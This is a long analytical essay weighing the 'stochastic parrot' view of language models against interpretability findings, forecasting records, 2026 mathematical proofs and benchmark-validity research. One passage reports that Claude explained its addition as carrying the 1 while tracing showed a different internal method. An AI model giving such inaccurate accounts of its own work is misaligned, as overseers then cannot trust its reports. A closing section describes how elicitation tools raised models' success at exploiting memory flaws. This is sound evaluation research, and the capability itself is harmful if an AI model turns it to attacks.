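The exact matches came from a model that could write out its reasoning. It could work out "her" first, then "mother's", and so on, which makes each piece of the final answer much more likely by the time the model writes it. This helps explain how a next-word predictor produces such an unlikely string, but it doesn't make the strong version correct, because the model still had to apply definitions it had just read.

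Familiar text still had a strong influence. Every model used the letter pairs slightly more after merely being shown them, and translation became much harder when the answer no longer looked like words. McCoy and colleagues would have expected both effects.

### What the base model showed

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong hypothesis is inadequate "even for base-model LLMs", but the results for their only base model, Llama 3, are much weaker. In the story experiment, its answers when told to use the letter pairs didn't differ reliably from its answers when only shown them (p = 0.23). In a random pairing of one story of each kind, the instructed one has the higher share about 57% of the time, with ties split evenly, compared with 50% by chance.

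Llama 3 did better on an easier translation task, where its answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were. But the correct answer reuses groups of letters from the prompt, so a model that copied fragments would also beat random strings. Llama 3's median similarity was zero on the digit task, where copying couldn't help. The best evidence for the base model is that it chose less similar verbs when the prompt asked for unrelated ones. Even then it followed the rule only loosely, and in one story it added "-qw" to "teacher" and "together" before it began repeating itself.

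Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe their question as whether language models can form abstractions under at least one configuration. One clear success is enough to show that they can. Qwen3's exact translations are good evidence for this narrower claim, but the study provides only weak evidence that base models can form abstractions.

The experiment doesn't confirm the strong version for base models either. Llama 3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and it sometimes continued the prompts as if they were part of a homework assignment or a research paper, including acknowledgments. A few sample sentences would probably have helped it identify the task, but they would also have given it surface patterns to copy, which the experiment was designed to prevent.

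### Reading a board inside a network

A correct answer doesn't show how a model produced it, so researchers also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. One method is probing, in which they train a small separate program, called a probe, to read some fact from the activations. Another is causal intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

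Li and colleagues used both methods on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Players take turns to place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

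Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers trained another network without the games that open on square C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and still only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A powerful probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, so they also tried the probes on an untrained network. The probes got about 26% of the squares wrong on the untrained network but only 1.7% at the best layer of the trained one, so the trained network had evidently computed most of the board already.

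A network may also contain information that it never uses. To check whether the network used its information about the board, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed the colour of one disc, which changes the set of legal moves. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions had an average of 2.68 mistakes before the intervention and 0.12 after it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are the most convincing because no game in training could have led to such a board.

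A simple linear probe, which just adds up weighted activations, did badly in this study, with errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler code, in which the network marks discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Its researchers could then alter a square by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer:

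x′ = x + αp

Here x is the original set of activations, p is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. The first probes had failed because they tested for black and white, which swap roles after every move. So a probe may fail simply because researchers looked for the wrong encoding.

Othello-GPT is strong evidence against the idea that next-token training can produce only surface statistics. When researchers edit the network's internal representation of the board without changing the list of past moves, its predictions follow the edited board. But the network has a vocabulary of only 60 tokens and a world with exact rules, so the result doesn't show what such training usually produces from ordinary text.

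### Good predictions without the underlying law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that several descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activations, and that an ordinary probe can't show which one the network relies on. They therefore looked at how a trained network generalises when it learns a new task from a little data.

In Othello, for example, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled examples, and checked its guesses for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels and calculated two scores:

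R = P(same guess | same board)

D = 1 − P(same guess | different boards)

A network that represents board positions should have a high R, because two games that reach the same position should get the same label. It also needs a reasonably high D, because a network that always outputs 1 has a perfect R but a D of zero.

The networks relied on the board only weakly. They tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves, even when the discs were in different places. This is compatible with the intervention results. Othello-GPT needs the board to work out legal moves over a whole game, but its training directly rewards only predicting the next move, and it seems to carry over what helps with that prediction to a new task.

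In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The forces the transformer predicted instead implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which was different for each sample of solar systems.

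The strong version doesn't explain this network well, because stored sequences wouldn't produce accurate orbits in new solar systems. But its good predictions didn't mean it had found Newton's law. Kepler predicted orbits from their geometry decades before Newton explained them with forces. Since the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, the network could probably predict orbits that way too. Anyone who wants to use such a network for a new physics problem should test it on that problem, however well it predicts orbits.

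*MetaOthello* (2026) helps clear up part of the dispute by defining a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. By that definition, Othello-GPT has one. Vafa and colleagues also want the network to prefer that representation when it learns something new. *MetaOthello* also makes the original test harder by training networks on variants of the game with conflicting rules, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards. A network then has to track which rules apply as well as where the discs are.

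### Arithmetic from many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how ordinary language models do arithmetic. They studied four open models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, answering prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps.

To find the components that mattered, they had the model work on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activations with those saved from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer's probability changed a lot, the component was important. The components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it got right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough.

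Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was most active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to features of a single number, such as whether it was even. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. Each rule makes the right answer only slightly more likely, but together they usually make it the most likely one. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

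Switching these rules off confirmed that the model used them. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. A model that worked column by column, as children learn to do at school, should have no part devoted to answers between 150 and 180.

Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its mistakes weren't caused by too few rules applying. But these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, which seems to be why the model got those problems wrong.

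Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise whole sums nor apply a robust algorithm. Of the evidence from inside language models discussed here, this is the closest to the parrot view, because the rules are narrow and the model learned them piece by piece. But a neuron that responds to the size of a difference does more than record which tokens appear together. The experiment covers only one-step answers with numbers up to about 1,000, which Llama 3 encodes as single tokens. A model that encodes digits separately, or writes out its working, might use another method. The researchers add that they chose the categories of rules themselves, and that people may see familiar rules where a network is doing something else.

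### Planning and reuse in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mixture in the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation made of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They traced how features affected one another, then tested the resulting explanation by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

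To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum as about 92. The other uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. Heuristics can therefore combine into a method that works for any pair of two-digit numbers, if the estimate is accurate enough.

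The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sums. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model uses the feature to predict 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version, because the citation has almost no surface resemblance to "36 + 59 =".

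When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, but the tracing showed no sign of that procedure. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately. Testers therefore can't find out which method a model used just by asking it.

The researchers also studied how the model writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of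 the time.

This finding refutes the common inference that a model trained to predict the next word can't plan ahead. Planning can improve that prediction, because the words in the middle of a line of verse depend on the rhyme the poet plans to end on. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised in the others, or the researchers' tools may have missed the plan.

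Claude can also combine facts. When it is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which looks like a memorised association. The model used both the two-step inference and the shortcut, so a correct answer alone couldn't have shown that either was present.

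Some of these features don't depend on a particular language. The model uses many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. We wouldn't expect this sharing from word co-occurrence within each language.

All these examples come from a selected set. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The interventions show that the mechanisms exist, but nobody knows what share of the model's ordinary answers depends on them.

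### Why mixed mechanisms fit neither slogan

None of these experiments could count against the weak version, because an internal board, a plan for a rhyme and a rule for adding 6 and 9 are all regularities that a network learned in training. The best evidence against the strong version is Othello-GPT's response to impossible boards, Claude's reuse of addition in a citation, and Qwen3's exact translations. One clear case of each is enough to show that surface statistics can't explain everything that trained networks do, but not how often surface statistics do explain an answer.

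The arithmetic and orbit results suggest a version in between, in which a model relies on many rules that are more general than word patterns but narrower than the principle a person would state. This version could be proved wrong by testing, because it predicts that a model will do well on most problems of a familiar kind, badly on scattered ones where its rules conflict, and worse still where few of its rules apply. A tester can look for these failures without seeing inside the model. Examining the model's internals helps explain what went wrong, as it did with the counting errors that Ait Hou and colleagues studied.

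Claude 3.5 Haiku used both an inference and a shortcut to answer the same question about Dallas. People who say "it's just pattern matching" and people who say "it really reasons" both assume that a model works in only one way. A tester who assumed it was all pattern matching wouldn't have looked for addition in a journal citation, and one who assumed it was all reasoning might have accepted, without checking, the model's explanation that it carried the 1.

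## How predictions from each view have fared

Anyone who plans tests or safeguards has to predict what the next model will be able to do, so we can compare the views by how accurately their proponents have predicted this. The comparison only works for predictions that specify a task and which systems will fail or succeed at it, and that were published before the result was known. Sceptics have made several such predictions since 2020.

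### Sums, bears and catapults

Bender and Koller put their clearest prediction in an appendix. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings.

GPT-3 had already proved this wrong by the time the paper was presented in July 2020. OpenAI had described the model, which was trained only to predict the next word, in late May. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got essentially every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model can't have been repeating memorized answers to most of them.

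Bender and Koller had correctly noticed that language models were bad at arithmetic, and even GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten five-digit additions right. But they were wrong to extend their result from GPT-2 to every model trained on text. They had tested a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest one, while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Their other two examples are harder to score. For the bear attack, they tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist gives the advice. GPT-2 produced advice to punch the bear and run to the store, and in another attempt produced only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". They thought GPT-2 failed because it hadn't learned what the words meant. They also wrote that a network's internal representations were insufficient to "correctly build a coconut catapult".

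Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and plans for catapults that sound workable, but they have learned from more than text, so their answers don't refute the argument that text alone can't teach meaning. A fair test would use a large base model trained only on text, and people would have to build the catapults it described. That defense doesn't apply to the arithmetic prediction, because GPT-3 was the kind of system the prediction covered.

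Some researchers were training translation models on separate collections of text in two languages, without matched translations. Bender and Koller also wrote that if these models became as accurate as systems trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that one might instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. GPT-3 later did about as well as strong conventional systems at translating French, German and Romanian into English, though it did much worse in the other direction and had probably seen some translations in training. Anyone who accepts the alternative conclusion has no reason to abandon Bender and Koller's original one, however well such models translate.

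### Retesting GPT-3's mistakes

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis published a set of GPT-3's failures at everyday reasoning in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. Given a story in which someone with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In other stories, it suggested sawing a door in half to get a table through a doorway and had a lawyer go to court in a bathing suit.

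Marcus and Davis found that GPT-3 could answer the grape juice question when they rephrased it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They said that users can't know in advance which wording will work, which is a good reason not to rely on a model. But they went further and concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more" and that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

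Two years later, Scott Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It answered four correctly, one questionably and one wrongly. Davis and Marcus (2022) objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that retesting only the failures can detect improvement but not deterioration.

They were right, and the effect can be large. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time, at random, and never improves. If a tester asks it 80 questions and then repeats the 40 it missed, the model will get about 20 of those right. If the tester repeats six failed prompts, the model will get at least four right about a third of the time.

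Davis and Marcus therefore reran their whole collection.

| Result | 2020 (157 tests) | 2022 (80 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Failure | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed answer | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

The standard error of the difference in success rates is about 7 percentage points, so the 5-point rise could easily be due to chance. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three more join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five. Both models chose their words partly at random, so one answer from each isn't enough to conclude that the newer model had lost the ability.

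The totals also don't reflect some progress. Davis and Marcus reported that the 2022 model gave far fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes, but they counted any clear error as a failure. In one story, a restaurant forgets to bring a spoon for the soup. The model sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, but failed because it added that the diner could ask for a fork if there were no spoons.

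In 2022, the rerun was stronger evidence for the sceptics than Alexander's six prompts were for the optimists. Current models answer questions like these with little trouble. Success on the original prompts is now weak evidence of that ability, because they have been online for years alongside explanations of GPT-3's mistakes, so a repeat of the experiment would need new ones.

### Claims about the future

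Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He thought that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. By the following year, ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly. LeCun's remark had by then put the answer into text, but a tester can avoid this problem by asking about a phone on a tray instead.

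In mid-2022, Marcus predicted five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. He offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on them, which Musk would have won if AI could do at least three of the five. These terms make the predictions easier to score than most sceptical claims. The deadline is more than two years away. The prediction about proofs looks the most doubtful after the events of autumn 2026, while the one about kitchens also depends on robots.

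Many people who don't hold the parrot view have also underestimated AI. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was unsolved for more than 160 years, until November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that just before the proof appeared, forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to a solution in about 2035, and that in July they had still pointed to the 2040s. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, because people don't always update them.

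Claude had put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and had called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The penalty used in next-word training, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, can also score forecasts. Claude's penalty was −ln(0.0005), or about 7.6. A forecast of 0.5% would have received a penalty of 5.3, and one of 10% a penalty of 2.3. Most statements that language models "will never" do something come without a probability, so nobody can score them this way.

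Forecasters can also overreact. P versus NP is the best-known open problem in theoretical computer science. Mowshowitz reports that within a week of the proof, the odds on a betting market that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the rise was too large.

### Hard tests since 2025

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it could no longer separate the best models.

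The two percentages are not perfectly comparable because of the revision. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, so exposure to them could explain part of its model's score, but probably not most of a rise of over 90 points.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, which are closer to ordinary work. People judged whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

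These results count against the prediction that models would stay near the bottom. But even the best model did worse than the professional on most of the freelance projects, despite the near-perfect scores in mathematics. Someone who followed McCoy and colleagues in asking what developers reward in training would have expected a gap in this direction, because a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem much more easily than whether a client will be happy with a design. The two scales aren't equivalent, however, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from training.

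### The proofs of autumn 2026

Any high benchmark score could come from answers in the training data, but a proof of an open problem could not, because nobody had written one to copy.

In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. In October, it released hundreds more results. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman from Proofs and Prompts, counts 722 articles in the October release. It cites OpenAI's figure that the models spent an average of three hours on each result.

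Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes the most important of these. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. A standard estimate of it is

Li(x) = ∫₂ˣ dt / ln t

Up to a trillion, there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error always stays this small in proportion, or more exactly that for some constant C and all x from 2 upwards

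|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows a larger error, up to a constant times xᶿ for some fixed θ below 1. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one.

Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof is in a sense recombination, as a defender of the parrot view might say, but it combined mathematical ideas into a valid argument that specialists had missed. This could count as completing a pattern only under the weak version of the hypothesis, which never predicted that a model would fail.

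On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The statement it proves comes from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof.

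These checks matter because the parrot view attributes apparent success to the reader's interpretation. When the octopus praises the coconut catapult, the person reading the message supplies all the meaning. A proof checker doesn't interpret an argument charitably, so it rejects even a fluent proof if one step is invalid.

The choice of problem also matters. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people could previously ask whether the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before anyone knew whether AI could prove it.

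The proof isn't the work of a language model alone. Alpöge describes steering the project towards a setting that resembled a simpler, already solved problem, and says Claude then supplied many of the decisive ideas and "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and the checks on the proof can't confirm this account of who contributed what. Claude could also use Lean to find its mistakes. Margaret Mitchell could say without contradicting herself that a system like this was never a stochastic parrot, but anyone who predicted that products built on language models would never do original mathematics was wrong.

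Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, says we may look back on the proof as the moment we realised that AI had overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". That may be true of proving theorems, but the freelance projects show that we can't infer from this that Claude is also better than people at easier work.

### Successes that didn't survive checking

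Sceptics have also been right when others claimed too much. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that US lawyers take to qualify, scoring around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this ranking seemed to be based on scores from the February sitting in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so they tend to score lower.

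Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among people taking the exam for the first time. Among people who passed, it was at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays. GPT-4's score was still high enough to pass, and Martínez had changed only the comparison group. Many people had understood the original claim to mean that GPT-4 was better than 90% of lawyers, but compared with new lawyers it was roughly average overall and poor at legal writing.

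In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. The site marked a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post.

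Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it fits the parrot view much better than solving the problems would have. Bloom exposed the error by asking whether the answer already existed, which a tester with that view would ask first. But anyone who concluded from the episode that language models couldn't solve open Erdős problems would have been proved wrong within seven months.

The announcement of the Riemann proof also contained an exaggeration, Alpöge's claim that the written version ran to over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted three days later that the number was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages. This did not affect the proof, which people had checked without relying on Alpöge's word.

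### Proof without insight

Bender and Koller predicted that models would be unable to do certain things. Some defenders of the parrot view don't think the record of predictions counts against them, because they never made a forecast. Bender calls the later phrase "stochastic parrot" a metaphor, which no theorem can refute, but that doesn't withdraw the earlier predictions.

A defender can also borrow an argument from the philosophy of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been arguments that people can understand and share. A mathematician who follows a proof has reason to believe the theorem without having to trust anyone else. A computer can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it, so mathematicians may have to rethink what they want from proofs.

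Friedman makes a related point in the essay on Proofs and Prompts. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority" until a person has studied the argument. After the Riemann proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

People didn't invent this standard to avoid giving AI credit for the Riemann hypothesis. Weatherall and Wolfson were already arguing in February 2026 that a proof's correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for its value to mathematicians. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*, online by May, quotes the late mathematician Bill Thurston, who thought mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves.

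This argument doesn't count against AI's capability, though, because anyone who complains that a correct proof gives no insight has already accepted that the proof is correct. De Toffoli and Duede open their article with "AI is proving a lot of important mathematical conjectures." The argument may show that AI has done less for mathematics than the headlines suggest, but for a tester who wants to know whether a system can settle a hard open problem, the answer is yes.

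The complaint is also about what people understand, which is separate from the model's ability to explain, and that ability can be tested. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a human-readable guide to the proof, written with Claude and two other AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide had reached 265 pages but still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. By 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had also cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. The shorter version passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

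A shorter proof isn't necessarily a clear one, and the guide may never become a satisfying explanation. But experts analysed the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks and recognised the ideas in it. Nobody understood the full proof in its first week, and predicting from this that it will remain unintelligible would repeat the mistake Bender and Koller made about arithmetic.

### Why real failures made poor forecasts

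GPT-2 couldn't add three and five, GPT-3 treated grape juice as deadly, and GPT-5 hadn't solved the Erdős problems. In each case the sceptics had found a real failure or a false claim. When they were wrong, it was usually about how long a failure would last.

Suppose a tester is choosing between two explanations of GPT-2's bad arithmetic. Either no model trained on text can learn to add, or only small ones can't. Both predict that GPT-2 will fail almost every time, so its failure doesn't favour either one. Testing increasingly large models would be much more informative, since only the second explanation predicts that scores will rise with size. Likewise, passing one bar exam doesn't show whether a model can practise law or only pass exams.

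Some failures lasted, usually in a milder form. Like GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 did better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, and models in 2026 still lose count on long lists. Marcus and Davis's complaint that users can't tell in advance when a model will go wrong has held up better than their claim that it learns only correlations between words. Predictions that models would remain unreliable have done better than predictions that they would never manage a task, partly because a single success refutes "never", while a model has to succeed nearly every time to count as reliable.

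## What each view leads researchers to test and fund

Someone who expects language models to stay unreliable will want to fund different research from someone who expects the next model to be much more capable. People on both sides have written recommendations for researchers, so we can compare these and see who followed them.

### Smaller datasets and other directions

In 2021, Bender and colleagues worried that researchers were putting too much effort into language models. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. In their view, much of this work aimed to beat tests that a model could pass without understanding anything, and it took time away from methods designed to capture meaning and from languages with little text online.

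"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that researchers weigh the cost of a project before choosing it. It cites an estimate that spending about $150,000 on a computer search for better network designs raised an English–German translation system's score by only 0.1 points on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns of "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset is undocumented and too large for anyone to document later. It proposes setting a budget for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. This would limit the size of models as well as datasets. One person would need about 3,000 working years to read GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text, though documenting a dataset doesn't require reading every page.

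"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends spending less effort on leaderboards and more on understanding how models achieve their scores. It also suggests pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. The exercise was meant to encourage researchers to consider a model's worst performance as well as its average performance and its hand-picked best results.

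Margaret Mitchell later took some of these ideas to the US Congress. In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate*, Mitchell (2024) asked for research grants to study how training data affects what models produce, and for a legal requirement to document the data. For example, Mitchell says that a model trained on images of children can probably generate them. Mitchell argues that controlled experiments on increasingly large models would let developers predict such behaviour before release.

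This way of forecasting what models will do follows naturally from the parrot view. It works best for behaviour that has a close counterpart in the training data, and Mitchell acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether models can produce anything without such a counterpart. It would also miss much of what models learn from rewards in post-training, unless the experiments varied the rewards too.

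The leading developers mostly ignored the advice about size and documentation. They kept building larger models, and they publish little about the training data.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

The sceptics had more success with benchmarks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected to treating a few popular datasets as measures of general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold an arbitrary selection of objects, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think a benchmark for "general" language understanding has the same problem, because any finite set of tasks reflects somebody's choice of what to include.

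Four years later, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well researchers justify such choices. The team searched 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

| What the paper did | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
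| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were for abilities that have no clear or agreed definition. Adding the papers that gave no definition brings the total to about 59% of the benchmarks. When two of the experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so small differences between these percentages mean little.

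*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites these results and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading" because they lack validity or evidence for it. That goes too far, because a test can work well even if its designers never explained why. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school word problems, generally valid for school mathematics, although they note its contamination and object to treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Their findings do show that readers often have no way to tell a good benchmark from a bad one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a European Commission review that reached a similar conclusion and listed nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks.

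Other researchers test validity by comparing scores across benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). The two sets of mathematics scores should also be more closely related to each other than to scores on history trivia (discriminant validity). If they aren't, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, the mathematics scores may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

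In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings on benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often matched as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same ability. But safety benchmarks presented as measuring the same thing often ranked models differently.

The result for abilities is hard to interpret because the open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at everything. Two benchmarks could therefore rank these models in the same order even if they measured different abilities. Comparing models of similar size would be a fairer test.

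Models' accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked their scores on reasoning tests more closely than their scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at answering questions.

### Looking for abilities a model might have

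Researchers who worry about underestimating models put more effort into elicitation. This matters most in dangerous-capability testing, where researchers check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks.

An unexpected attack does more harm than unnecessary preparation, but safety testers have a further reason to fear missing an ability. Once a company releases a model, thousands of people can experiment with it for longer than any tester did, using tools that didn't exist at the time of the test. If anyone can download the model's parameters, the company can't withdraw it.

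Suppose a model succeeds at an attack once in 100 attempts. A tester who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10. If attackers make 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%.

Better tools can change a result just as much. In April 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included small programs with security flaws, and found that language models were poor at exploiting them. Two months later, in *Project Naptime*, Google security researchers Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand gave models a debugger, a code browser and a way to run Python, let them reason at length, and allowed repeated attempts at each problem. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows, a kind of memory flaw, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on harder memory flaws.

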